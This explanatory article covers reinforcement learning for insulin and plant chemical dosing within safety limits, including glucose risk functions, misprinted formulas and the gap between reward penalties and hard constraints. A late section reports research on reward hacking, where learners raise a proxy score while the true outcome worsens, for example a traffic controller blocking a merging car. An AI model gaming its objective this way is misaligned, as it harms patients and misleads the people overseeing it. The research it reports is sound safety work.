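# Reinforcement learning for dosing on live patients and industrial plants within safety limits

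## What it means to learn a dose on a live patient or plant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves a rule for choosing actions by trying them, recording what follows, and shifting the rule towards those that scored well. It suits problems made of many linked decisions, such as dosing, where each dose of a drug or chemical changes the conditions for the next. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews dosing systems that range from minute-by-minute control of an infusion to regimens planned over months. Much of reinforcement learning was developed on games and simulators, where a bad trial does no harm, but every trial on a patient or working plant is a real dose that can do damage.

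Insulin is the best-documented case. This hormone lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes cannot make it, so they have to take it by injection or through a pump. A dose that is too small leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which damages the body over years, and one that is too large makes it fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause coma or death if severe.

*SWIIM study protocol*, the plan for a study of children's diabetes care, uses the standard glucose bands: a target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L); a more serious low under 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L); and a more serious high over 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L). Time in range is the share of readings inside the target range, and time below range is the share under 70 mg/dL. A 2019 international consensus recommends that most adults spend more than 70% of the day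 in range and less than 4% (just under an hour) below it, according to *Time in Range as a Marker of Concurrent Glycemic and Lipid Improvement*.

In insulin treatment, basal insulin is the steady background supply, and a bolus is a larger dose for a meal or a high glucose reading. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose, in mg/dL.

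### One loop, two settings

Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an automatic insulin system as a continuous glucose monitor worn on the body, a pump, and an algorithm between them. The monitor estimates glucose, the algorithm chooses a dose, and the pump delivers it. Five minutes later the monitor produces another reading.

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, framed this loop as a learning problem on 30 simulated patients. The **state** is the information available when a dose is due, here the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses (48 of each). The **action** is the amount of insulin for the next five minutes. The **reward** is a score for each step. The team used the negative of a danger score for the current glucose, so safer readings scored higher. The **policy**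 is the rule that maps the state to the action, here a neural network.

The original reward unintentionally gave the best total to a policy that drove glucose to an extreme quickly, because every step scored below zero and the simulation stopped when glucose became extreme. To correct this, the team added a penalty of 100,000 points for any run in which glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

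Dosing chemicals at a plant follows the same loop, but more slowly. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a working drinking-water plant that draws from a river. Chemicals in a mixing tank make the dissolved solids clump together, and a membrane then filters them out. Sensors measure turbidity (the cloudiness of the water), acidity, temperature, flow and the pressure on the membrane. The study's system predicted sensor readings and did not set the dose. For a system that did, the state would be the readings and recent chemical doses, the action would be the dosing rate, and the reward might favour clear water and low chemical use. Operators typically change the rate no more than once a day. A change affects the filter pressure within 30 minutes, but the damage from persistent overdosing can take months to show up as a less efficient filter.

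### Writing the limit into the problem

Reinforcement learning usually treats such a loop as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward. The policy π is judged by its return, the expected sum of rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost c, which counts whatever the designers want to restrict, and a limit d on its expected total:

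maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible set as the policies that meet the limit. The learner searches this set for the policy with the highest return.

A limit on expected cost doesn't distinguish many brief lows from one long one. Suppose the cost is 1 for each glucose reading below 54 mg/dL and, ignoring the discount, the limit allows 1% of readings. A policy that causes 14 minutes of such lows every day meets the limit. So does a policy that causes none for 99 days and then keeps the patient below 54 for a whole day, which the patient might not survive. Long-term glucose averages have the same weakness, because two patients can share an average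 even though one stays near the target and the other swings between highs and lows.

Besides limiting the expected total, designers can require that no single dose exceeds a maximum, or that pressure in a vessel never passes its limit, since one excess may be enough to cause an explosion. They can also cap the probability that a failure ever happens. Kushwaha and colleagues note that most of the research uses the expected total, and that policies whose limits must hold at every moment are much harder to learn and often rely on an external check on each action. Readers therefore need to know which kind of limit a policy satisfies to interpret a claim that it is "feasible".

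### Why a dose is hard to learn

*Update on Drugs to Treat Diabetes* reports that rapid-acting insulin begins to work after about 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. *Feature Transformation for Efficient Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* describes an effect that fades over about six hours. A policy that chooses a dose every five minutes therefore makes about 70 more decisions while the first dose is still acting, and when glucose falls, one cannot tell from the data which of those doses caused it.

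Delay also makes it easy to give too much. On a hypothetical afternoon with no food or exercise, a person has a correction factor of 40 and a target of 120 mg/dL, and each dose acts evenly over four hours. A naive policy uses only the current reading. Once an hour it gives (glucose − 120) ÷ 40 units, rounded to a tenth, or nothing if glucose is under the target.

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Dose (units) | Insulin still to act, after the dose (units) |
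|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15:00 | 180 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 16:00 | 145 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 17:00 | 104 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 18:00 | 63 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 19:00 | 42 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 20:00 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Each dose is right for the reading it was based on, but together the doses are dangerous, a problem clinicians call insulin stacking. At 17:00 the reading is a comfortable 104 mg/dL, but 1.7 units of insulin have yet to act, enough to lower it by another 68 mg/dL. The pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove what it has already given. The person can eat carbohydrate if they are awake and aware of the problem.

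The usual defence is to estimate insulin on board, the part of earlier doses that is still active, and subtract it from any new correction. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a calculator that assumes a straight-line decline, so with a four-hour duration, 5 of 10 units remain after two hours. On the invented afternoon, the policy would estimate that 1.5 units were still active at 15:00. The formula's correction is also 1.5 units, so the policy would give nothing, and glucose would settle at 120 by 18:00. A learner's state has to include past doses because a reading of 104 requires a different action with 1.7 units on board than with none.

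The subtraction works only if the duration setting is right. Insulin can act for two to eight hours, according to *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, and too short a setting leaves active insulin out of the calculation. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* reports that the setting has no agreed standard and that many patients and clinicians enter times that are too short.

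People also respond very differently to the same dose. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a position statement of the Brazilian Diabetes Society, suggests correction factors of 80 for sensitive patients (including the frail and elderly), 40 for most, and 20 for those with insulin resistance. The 2-unit dose at the top of the table would by itself take the resistant patient from 200 to 160 mg/dL and the sensitive one from 200 to 40. *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* points out that exercise, illness and food also change one person's need for basal insulin from day to day and even from minute to minute. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a policy never observes the bodily traits behind these differences, so it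 has to infer them from how glucose changes.

Some disturbances also come without notice. Many systems rely on users to announce meals, and users forget or announce them wrongly. In *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients*, patients made significant errors about the carbohydrate in 56% of cooked meals and correctly estimated it in 19%. At the water plant, the disturbances include sediment from the spring thaw, changes in runoff from upstream farms, and sudden demand on the pumps when there is a fire in the town. Janjua and colleagues consider it impractical to fit sensors for all of these.

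Sensor readings also contain errors. When Dénes-Fazakas and colleagues added realistic monitor noise to their simulated patients, training became extremely difficult, and the resulting policies avoided low blood glucose but led to significant highs. At the water plant, dirt and moisture make readings noisy until an operator cleans the sensor. Cleaning changes the character of the signal, which can look in the data like a change in the river.

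### Who acts, and when the policy changes

How much these difficulties matter depends on how much freedom the system has. In the most cautious arrangement the policy only advises, and a clinician or plant operator approves each dose or setting. *AIDCare* describes a clinician-supervised calculator for mealtime insulin:

dose = min( maximum dose, max( 0, carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board ) )

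The patient confirms the carbohydrate estimate, and clinicians set and lock the personal factors. The formula doesn't use reinforcement learning, but a learned policy could take its place.

Nobody can approve a dose every five minutes through the night, so other systems set the dose themselves. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which in September 2016 became the first automated insulin system to win approval, adjusts basal insulin every five minutes with a conventional control algorithm (*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*). The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a fixed policy, which engineers train beforehand, usually in a simulator, and leave unchanged in use. Janjua and colleagues cite controllers for stratospheric balloons and for the plasma in a fusion reactor as examples. Such a policy can change the dose at every step without learning,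 but accounts of "adaptive" dosing often fail to distinguish between the two.

In a third arrangement, engineers retrain the policy between periods of use. Janjua and colleagues mention a heating and cooling system whose learning controller was updated once a day. An interval like this gives engineers time to test each new version before using it. In the last arrangement, the policy changes while it is in use, perhaps after every reading, which leaves little or no time for testing. Both arrangements are live learning if the new data come from the patients or plant that the policy controls.

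There are good reasons to keep updating a model while it is in use. At the water plant, a predictor that kept learning beat one that stopped learning after training on past records, because the river kept changing. But a bad update there produced only a bad forecast.

A change in how doses are chosen can affect one patient or all of them. Fitting a dose to one person can mean adjusting a few numbers, such as the correction factor, inside a rule that stays the same for everybody. Fox and colleagues instead retrained a whole network for each simulated patient, starting from one already trained on another patient. In either case, a mistake affects only one person. A mistaken change to a shared policy affects everyone at once, and a good average can hide the patients who do worse because of it. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), one policy for all simulated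 patients raised average time in range by about 4.5%, but individual patients' time in range still varied from around 50% to above 80%.

### Safe in every version

Most studies of safe reinforcement learning judge the final policy. A live learner's intermediate policies must all be safe too, a requirement that Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) state in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They add that nobody can end the interaction just before a violation once it has begun, a condition that closely fits patients and plants. On the invented afternoon, for example, switching off the learner at 17:00 would have changed nothing.

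Ordinary trial and error cannot meet this test. The learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it, and a penalty for harm, however large, lowers the action's score only after the harm appears in the data. Fox and colleagues gave up one standard learning method partly because trying large doses at the wrong moment was too dangerous.

The number of trials is another obstacle. Fox and colleagues needed 300 rounds of 20 simulated days to train a network from scratch for each patient, equivalent to more than 16 years of treatment. Even adapting a network from another patient took 1,000 days. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) similarly concludes that a method that needs thousands of interactions cannot learn directly on expensive industrial machinery in continuous operation.

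The policies also did not improve steadily over those years. When Fox and colleagues used the version from the last round of training, almost half of the ten-day test runs ended with glucose below 5 mg/dL, which they counted as catastrophic failure. When they chose the version with the lowest risk on separate validation data, nearly a fifth of runs still failed. The rate fell to 0.07% only when they first discarded every version that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL in validation. The simulated patients could not eat to raise their glucose, so these figures overstate the risk to real patients. Still, the remedy depended on trying many versions and discarding the bad ones, and on a live patient the bad ones would have controlled real insulin doses before they were discarded.

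A live learner instead needs a region in which it can act and still be able to stay within the limits later. Yang and colleagues call this a feasible zone: a set of pairs of state and action in which every state meets the limits and every action leads to another state in the set. The second condition is harder to meet. At 17:00 the invented patient's glucose was well within its limits, but the patient had already left any feasible zone that insulin alone could maintain, because no dose, not even zero, would have prevented the low. Drawing such a zone requires some knowledge, before the first live trial, of how the body or plant responds. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration is almost impossible without any such knowledge.

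## How dangerous ranges are turned into a number

Designers have to decide how dangerous each reading is before they can write a reward or draw a feasible zone. For glucose, equal distances from the target in mg/dL don't mean equal danger. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* gives an example with a target of 100 mg/dL. A reading of 300 is four times as far from the target as a reading of 50, but the person at 50 is in more immediate danger.

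The mismatch matters as soon as a learner optimises the number. If the reward is minus the squared distance from 100, a reading of 50 scores −2,500 and a reading of 300 scores −40,000, so the learner does better with fifteen readings at 50 than with one at 300. The mismatch also affects ordinary statistics. In his review *Diabetes Technology*, Boris Kovatchev, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, advises against using the standard deviation to measure glucose swings, because high readings dominate it and lows barely change it.

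Time in range, the share of readings within the target range, avoids the problem but discards too much information. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* points out that time in range does not distinguish low from high excursions. The measure also treats 181 and 400 mg/dL alike. Fox and colleagues tried time in range and distance from a target as rewards, but chose a curved risk function because it led to less hypoglycaemia.

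### Kovatchev's index

Kovatchev and colleagues corrected the lopsided scale by bending it. Their function maps a glucose reading G, in mg/dL, to a signed number f, and then squares it to get a risk r:

f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

r(G) = 10 × f(G)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which squeezes high readings together and spreads low ones apart. The value of f is negative for low readings, positive for high ones and zero at 112.5 mg/dL. For a reading of 54 mg/dL, the logarithm is 3.989, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.481. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.900, multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.359, and ten times the square of that is 18.5. The same steps give 7.8 at 70 mg/dL, 7.7 at 180 and 22.4 at 250.

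On this scale, a fall in blood glucose from 70 to 50 mg/dL adds about as much risk as a rise from 180 to 250 mg/dL, roughly 14.7 points each. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) uses that comparison to justify the function as a penalty for its learner, since the rise is more than three times as large in mg/dL.

The constants in Kovatchev's function depend on the glucose ranges chosen. The standard constants make the span from 20 to 600 mg/dL symmetric, with a risk of 100 at either end. They also give 70 and 180 the same risk, so anyone who uses them accepts the judgement that those two levels are equally dangerous. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management*, a study of low glucose after weight-loss surgery, recalculated the function for a sensor that reads from 40 to 500 mg/dL and a target range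 of 70 to 140, which lowered the point of zero risk to about 96 mg/dL.

To score a whole day or month, clinicians average the risks of lows and highs separately. Let rl(G) equal r(G) for readings below 112.5 mg/dL and zero otherwise, and let rh(G) equal r(G) for readings above 112.5 and zero otherwise. For n readings, the low and high blood glucose indices are:

LBGI = (1/n) Σ rl(Gᵢ)

HBGI = (1/n) Σ rh(Gᵢ)

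Their sum is the overall risk index. In the studies that Kovatchev reviews, the low index typically accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in significant hypoglycaemia over the next three to six months. This is good evidence that the index tracks a person's tendency to have low blood glucose, but much weaker evidence that r is the right score for a single five-minute reading, as a learner uses it.

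### Magni's function and the choice between them

In 2007 Magni and colleagues published a variant with the same structure and different constants, and this is the function that Fox and colleagues chose for their reward:

risk(G) = 10 × {3.5506 × [(ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932]}²

It assigns 25 points to both 70 and 280 mg/dL, whereas Kovatchev's function gives 70 the same score as 180. This change raises the glucose level with the lowest score to about 139 mg/dL and penalizes low glucose far more heavily.

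| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 84.3 |
| 54 | 18.5 | 48.0 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 139 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| 300 | 34.0 | 30.1 |

The two functions rank low and high glucose differently. Kovatchev's function makes a reading of 54 mg/dL slightly less risky than 250 and about as risky as 232. Magni's makes 54 nearly three times as risky as 250 and about as risky as 368. The rankings also differ within the target range, where Magni's function assigns more risk to 100 mg/dL than to 180.

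Suppose a patient will stay at 250 mg/dL for the next hour unless the policy gives a correction, which will bring them to 112.5 or, if they turn out to be sensitive to insulin, to 54. Under Kovatchev's function, the correction scores better even if the low is certain, because the risk is 18.5 at 54 and 22.4 at 250. Under Magni's function, it scores better only if the chance of the low is below about one in three. A clinician would probably accept neither answer, but a learner trained on Magni's function will at least withhold the correction when the chance of a low is higher than that. It will also tend to keep glucose higher, because Magni's function assigns the lowest risk to a reading of 139.

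Researchers use both functions. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained with Magni's. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained the same algorithm with each function, as baselines for its own reward, and describes Magni's as stricter on low glucose. Reported "risk" values are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which function was used.

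### Errors in the printed formulas

Several papers print these functions with mistakes, some of which would be dangerous if a programmer copied them. The mildest is a wrong multiplier in Magni's function. Fox and colleagues print it as 3.35506, which gives 22.3 points at 70 mg/dL instead of the 25 they state. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* prints 3.5506, which gives 25. This error scales every score by the same factor, so on its own it doesn't change which policy is best.

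A misplaced bracket is far worse. Fox and colleagues print Magni's function with the multiplier applied only to the logarithm term, when it should also apply to the constant subtracted from that term. As printed, the formula's safest point is about 3 mg/dL, so a learner that followed it would keep pushing glucose down. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas* prints Kovatchev's function with the same error, which puts the safest point at about 25 mg/dL. The values Fox and colleagues state fit only the correct form, so their error is probably in the typesetting.

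Using the wrong glucose units can make a dangerous reading score as safer than a normal one. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives Magni's constants for mg/dL but labels the glucose value as mmol/L. If the code also applied those constants to values in mmol/L, every realistic reading would fall on the low side of the curve, and 20 mmol/L (360 mg/dL), a severe high, would score as safer than 6 mmol/L. Kovatchev's function has separate constants for mmol/L: a multiplier of 1.794, a power of 1.026 and a subtracted term of 1.861.

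Checking a few values catches all of these errors. Kovatchev's function should return 7.8 at 70 mg/dL, zero at 112.5 and 7.7 at 180. Magni's should return 25 at both 70 and 280, and nearly zero at 139.

### The reward inside RL-DITR

The choice of function has already reached patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, the commoner form, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Its reward for each glucose reading, with r as Kovatchev's risk, is:

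reward(G) = −1, if G is below 70 mg/dL

reward(G) = 1 − min(r(G), 15.5) ÷ 7.75, otherwise

The paper attributes the formula to Magni, but the constants are Kovatchev's. The bracket is misplaced here too, so the formula as written would give a reward of −1 for every reading. The divisor of 7.75 matches Kovatchev's risk at 70 and 180, so the intended formula is fairly clear.

The reward is 1 at a glucose reading of 112.5 mg/dL and close to 0 at 70 and at 180. Above 180 it falls gradually to −1 at about 219 and stays there. Below 70 it drops abruptly, from near 0 at 70 to −1 at 69, and it is still −1 at 40. A mild low, a life-threatening low and a reading of 400 therefore all get the same reward.

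RL-DITR divides the day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime. Its reward penalizes each low reading by the same amount, however low it is. A day with one reading of 40 and six at 112.5 scores 5 points, while a day with two readings of 69 and five at 112.5 scores only 3. On this reward alone, the learner should choose the day with the reading of 40.

Wang and colleagues checked the reward by comparing the total reward predicted for each patient with the share of that patient's readings in range. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.80 in data from the hospitals used for development and 0.73 in outside data. This is reassuring for ordinary control, but the check could not have revealed the reward's flat floor, because the share in range is also insensitive to the depth of a low. Training also penalised departures from clinicians' doses, and physicians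 could reject any recommendation. Without those protections, nothing would discourage a live learner from causing deeper lows.

### What an average hides

Kovatchev's function distinguishes a reading of 69 mg/dL from one of 40, but averaging the readings hides much of the difference. Suppose a monitor records 288 readings in a day. Six of them, covering half an hour, are at 45 mg/dL, and the rest are at 112.5. Each low reading has a risk of 28.7, but the six together raise the day's mean risk by only 0.6. A person who spent the whole day at a steady, harmless 99 mg/dL would have the same low index. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* notes more generally that a high low index may reflect many mild lows, a few serious ones, or a mixture.

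One remedy is to score each day by its worst readings. *Glucose dysregulation and glycemic phenotyping in chronic migraine* describes the average daily risk range, which adds each day's highest low-side risk to its highest high-side risk and averages the sums over days. The day with the half-hour low would score 28.7 instead of 0.6. According to Kovatchev's review, people with a range above 40 had more than six times the hypoglycaemia risk of people with a range below 20. But the measure ignores how long a reading lasts within the day, so five minutes at 45 and five hours at 45 count the same, and averaging over days can still hide a single bad day.

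A risk function applied to the current glucose reading also ignores insulin that has yet to act. In the invented example of stacked doses, the 17:00 reading had a Kovatchev risk of only 0.2, although a severe low was already on its way. Kwon and colleagues therefore compute their reward and cost from predicted glucose over the next two hours.

### Separate limits for separate bands

Clinical targets deal with the problem of averages by limiting each dangerous band on its own. Besides its 4% limit on readings below 70 mg/dL, the 2019 international consensus sets these limits for most adults:

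- less than 1% of readings below 54 mg/dL, as part of that 4%
- less than 25% above 180 mg/dL, including less than 5% above 250

For older people and others at high risk from lows, it asks for less than 1% below 70.

A limit at 70 mg/dL isn't enough, as the day with half an hour at 45 mg/dL shows. Its six low readings make up 2.1% of the day, which is within the 4% allowance for readings below 70 but more than twice the 1% allowance for readings below 54. Both limits are averages, so the same half hour once a fortnight would pass both. To rule out such episodes, a designer has to limit them individually, for instance by counting any spell below 54 as a violation whatever the monthly percentage.

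The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) combines the bands into one score. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index*, an analysis of a trial in adults with type 1 diabetes, gives the formula, in which each band stands for the percentage of time that a person spends in it:

GRI = 3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high)

The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) has a maximum of 100, and lower is better. Each percentage point of time adds 3.0 to the score in the very low band (below 54 mg/dL), 2.4 in the low band, 1.6 in the very high band (above 250 mg/dL) and 0.8 in the high band. A person exactly at all the consensus limits would have a GRI of about 34.

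The weights reflect expert opinion. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how 330 experienced clinicians ranked two-week glucose traces from 225 adults who used insulin, and how researchers fitted a formula to predict the rankings. Nobody has yet shown how well the score predicts long-term complications. Still, the weights are relevant to choosing between the two risk functions. They count a minute below 54 nearly twice as much as a minute above 250. Magni's function also treats the low reading as worse, while Kovatchev's does the reverse.

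The GRI would make a poor reward by itself. It changes in steps, so readings of 53 and 40 mg/dL receive the same penalty. *Development of a three-dimensional scoring model* contrasts these steps with the smooth low and high indices, in which a small change in glucose cannot have a dramatic effect. It also notes that scores meant to measure overall control tend to track time in range closely and miss the risk of lows. A person who spends 63% of the time above 250 mg/dL already has the maximum GRI of 100, so a policy that then added lows would receive no further penalty.

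### An equivalent for plants

A chemical plant has dozens of quantities to watch, and no single curve can cover pressure, acidity and flow. Engineers do commonly set two limits for a critical quantity. At the alarm limit, operators get a warning. At the trip limit, an interlock (a protection that works independently of the controller) forces the plant into a safe state, for example by shutting a valve. Those limits make it possible to put different sensors on one scale. The following formula is an illustration and not an industry standard:

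excess = (reading − alarm limit) ÷ (trip limit − alarm limit)

An excess below zero counts as zero. If a vessel has a pressure alarm at 8 bar and a trip at 10 bar, a reading of 9 bar gives an excess of 0.5. The formula also works for quantities that are dangerous when low. With an acidity alarm at pH 6.5 and a trip at pH 6.0, a reading of 6.25 also gives 0.5, because the signs cancel. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related quantity, a "relative safety margin" that stays at or above zero as long as a safety condition holds. Unlike the excess, this margin shrinks as danger approaches.

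Averaging is as misleading here as it is with glucose. If nine sensors have an excess of zero and the tenth is at 0.9, the mean is only 0.09 even though the plant is close to a shutdown. Taking the largest excess avoids this. Adding up the squared excesses is a compromise, in which one sensor at 0.8 counts four times as much as four sensors at 0.2 combined.

The scale gives an excess of 1 on a pump the same weight as an excess of 1 on a reactor vessel, even though tripping the pump may halt production for an hour and the vessel may endanger lives. It can also miss slow damage, such as the filter wear from overdosing at the drinking-water plant, because the filter pressure could stay below its alarm limit while the wear builds up. To account for that wear, a designer would have to penalize use of the chemical itself.

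### Reward or constraint

Designers can put a numerical measure of danger in the reward, where the learner trades it off against other goals, or in a constraint, which sets a limit on it. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes avoiding hypoglycaemia as a hard constraint but pursues this aim through a reward built on Kovatchev's index.

A learner will accept a penalty in the reward whenever the return is high enough. In the simulations of *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, each of 288 daily readings earns between 0 and 1 point, but a reading below 40 mg/dL subtracts 15 points and ends the run. A policy that averages 0.9 all day earns 259 points, while one that earns full marks until the last reading, then lets glucose fall below 40, earns 272. The same fall at noon would lower the total by about 144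 more points, because the run would end before the afternoon's readings. The system needs its separate limiter on doses because this reward can favor a policy that ends in a dangerous low.

Discounting makes a large penalty less effective than its size suggests. Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 points when a run ended in an extreme reading, but used a discount factor of 0.99 for every five-minute step. After a day, or 288 steps, the factor is about 0.055, so a crash one day ahead lowers the learner's score by only about 5,500 points. A full day at 250 mg/dL, discounted the same way, lowers it by about 1,660. On those two terms alone, the learner would score better by accepting a chance of nearly one in three of a crash tomorrow to avoid a day at 250 today. When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained network to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward,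 so that continuing the run raised the score at any reading between about 36 and 570 mg/dL.

Under a constraint, no amount of time in range can make up for exceeding the limit. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes* combines a weighted penalty with constraints. It computes doses of insulin and glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose) by minimising a weighted sum of Kovatchev's risk and the amounts of both drugs. It also requires glucose to stay between fixed bounds at every moment, and it caps the rate and the total of each drug. The weights can then express preferences about comfort or cost without changing the bounds.

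However, calling a method "constrained" does not guarantee that it always stays within its limits. Cao and colleagues point out that many constrained learning methods allow temporary violations during training in exchange for better performance later, whereas a hard constraint applies at every step. Penalties in a planner, like penalties in a reward, discourage violations but do not prevent them. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* describes a controller that penalizes the square of any predicted excursion below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, and calls these penalties "algorithmic penalties rather than clinical guarantees".

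### When the reward leaves something out

Even a well-shaped risk function can be the wrong objective if it omits something that matters. Reward hacking occurs when a learner raises the score it optimises (the proxy reward) at the expense of the outcome people want (the true reward). In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in four simulated tasks, including the glucose simulator that Fox and colleagues had used. They trained networks of very different sizes on nine flawed proxies and scored the resulting policies on the true rewards.

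In the glucose task, the proxy was a risk measure from Kovatchev's work and ignored what the treatment cost the patient. The true reward fell as the learners improved on the proxy. This decline was gradual, whereas in four of the other cases behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one of those, a traffic controller stopped a car from joining a motorway because blocking it raised the average speed of the cars already there. A gradual decline is easier to catch, but only by measuring the true outcome, because the proxy score keeps improving throughout.

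This experiment concerns money, not bodily harm, so it doesn't show that Kovatchev's index leads to dangerous doses. The later *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reverses the roles. Its glucose proxy counts only the patient's expected costs and its true reward measures only health risk, which is closer to what would worry a hospital. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives the terms of a cost reward of this kind, which penalizes one unit of insulin about 2.5 times as much as one time-step of low glucose.

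Those terms include no penalty for high glucose. Taken alone, they make it best to give no insulin, which would be fatal for someone with type 1 diabetes, because an untreated patient has no drug costs and no lows caused by treatment. Each term looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when designers work out which policy would score highest, which they can do on paper before training begins.

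If designers miss a fault in the reward, they can try to correct it afterwards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the designer's proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a trusted reference policy. A person then compares pairs of runs and picks the better one. Where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, the correction is kept close to zero. Where the proxy was wrong, the method is biased towards lowering the worse run's score, on the assumption that most faulty rewards are too generous to bad behaviour. It matched or beat the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking tasks and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

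In those experiments, a formula that imitates human preferences made the comparisons instead of clinicians, who would be less consistent. The procedure also requires running the policy trained on the faulty reward so that a person can judge its bad runs. On a patient or a working plant, those runs would cause the harm that the repair is meant to prevent, so the early rounds have to take place in a simulator.

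## Preparing the first policy from simulators and past records

Most work on insulin dosing starts with simulated patients, because trials on them are harmless and fast. According to *Diabetes Technology*, the UVA/Padova simulator, built by the universities of Virginia and Padova, runs a day of automatic insulin control in under two seconds. At that speed, the 6,000 days of treatment that Fox and colleagues needed to train one patient's network would take less than three and a half hours to simulate. A designer can also start from records of past treatment or from the controller already in use.

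### A simulated patient

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the three parts of the UVA/Padova simulator: a set of simulated people, a glucose sensor with realistic errors and an insulin pump. Each person is a system of equations describing how glucose and insulin move between compartments, which work like tanks with flows in and out. Glucose from food passes through the stomach and gut into the blood, and the liver adds more. The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, other tissues take up more of it when insulin is present, and the kidneys remove some when the level is very high. Insulin from the pump reaches the blood after a delay. Each person has 26 adjustable parameters, and the most important are the insulin sensitivity of the liver and of the other tissues. The original population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and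 100 children.

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin control. Three months later the agency permitted a clinical trial based on simulation alone. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* reports that developers can also test modified insulins and glucose sensors this way. Papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", but the acceptance covers only the step before human trials and does not extend to policies trained on the simulator. Kovatchev and colleagues warn that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in people. Many reinforcement learning studies use Simglucose, an open-source version with only 30 simulated people, described in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*.

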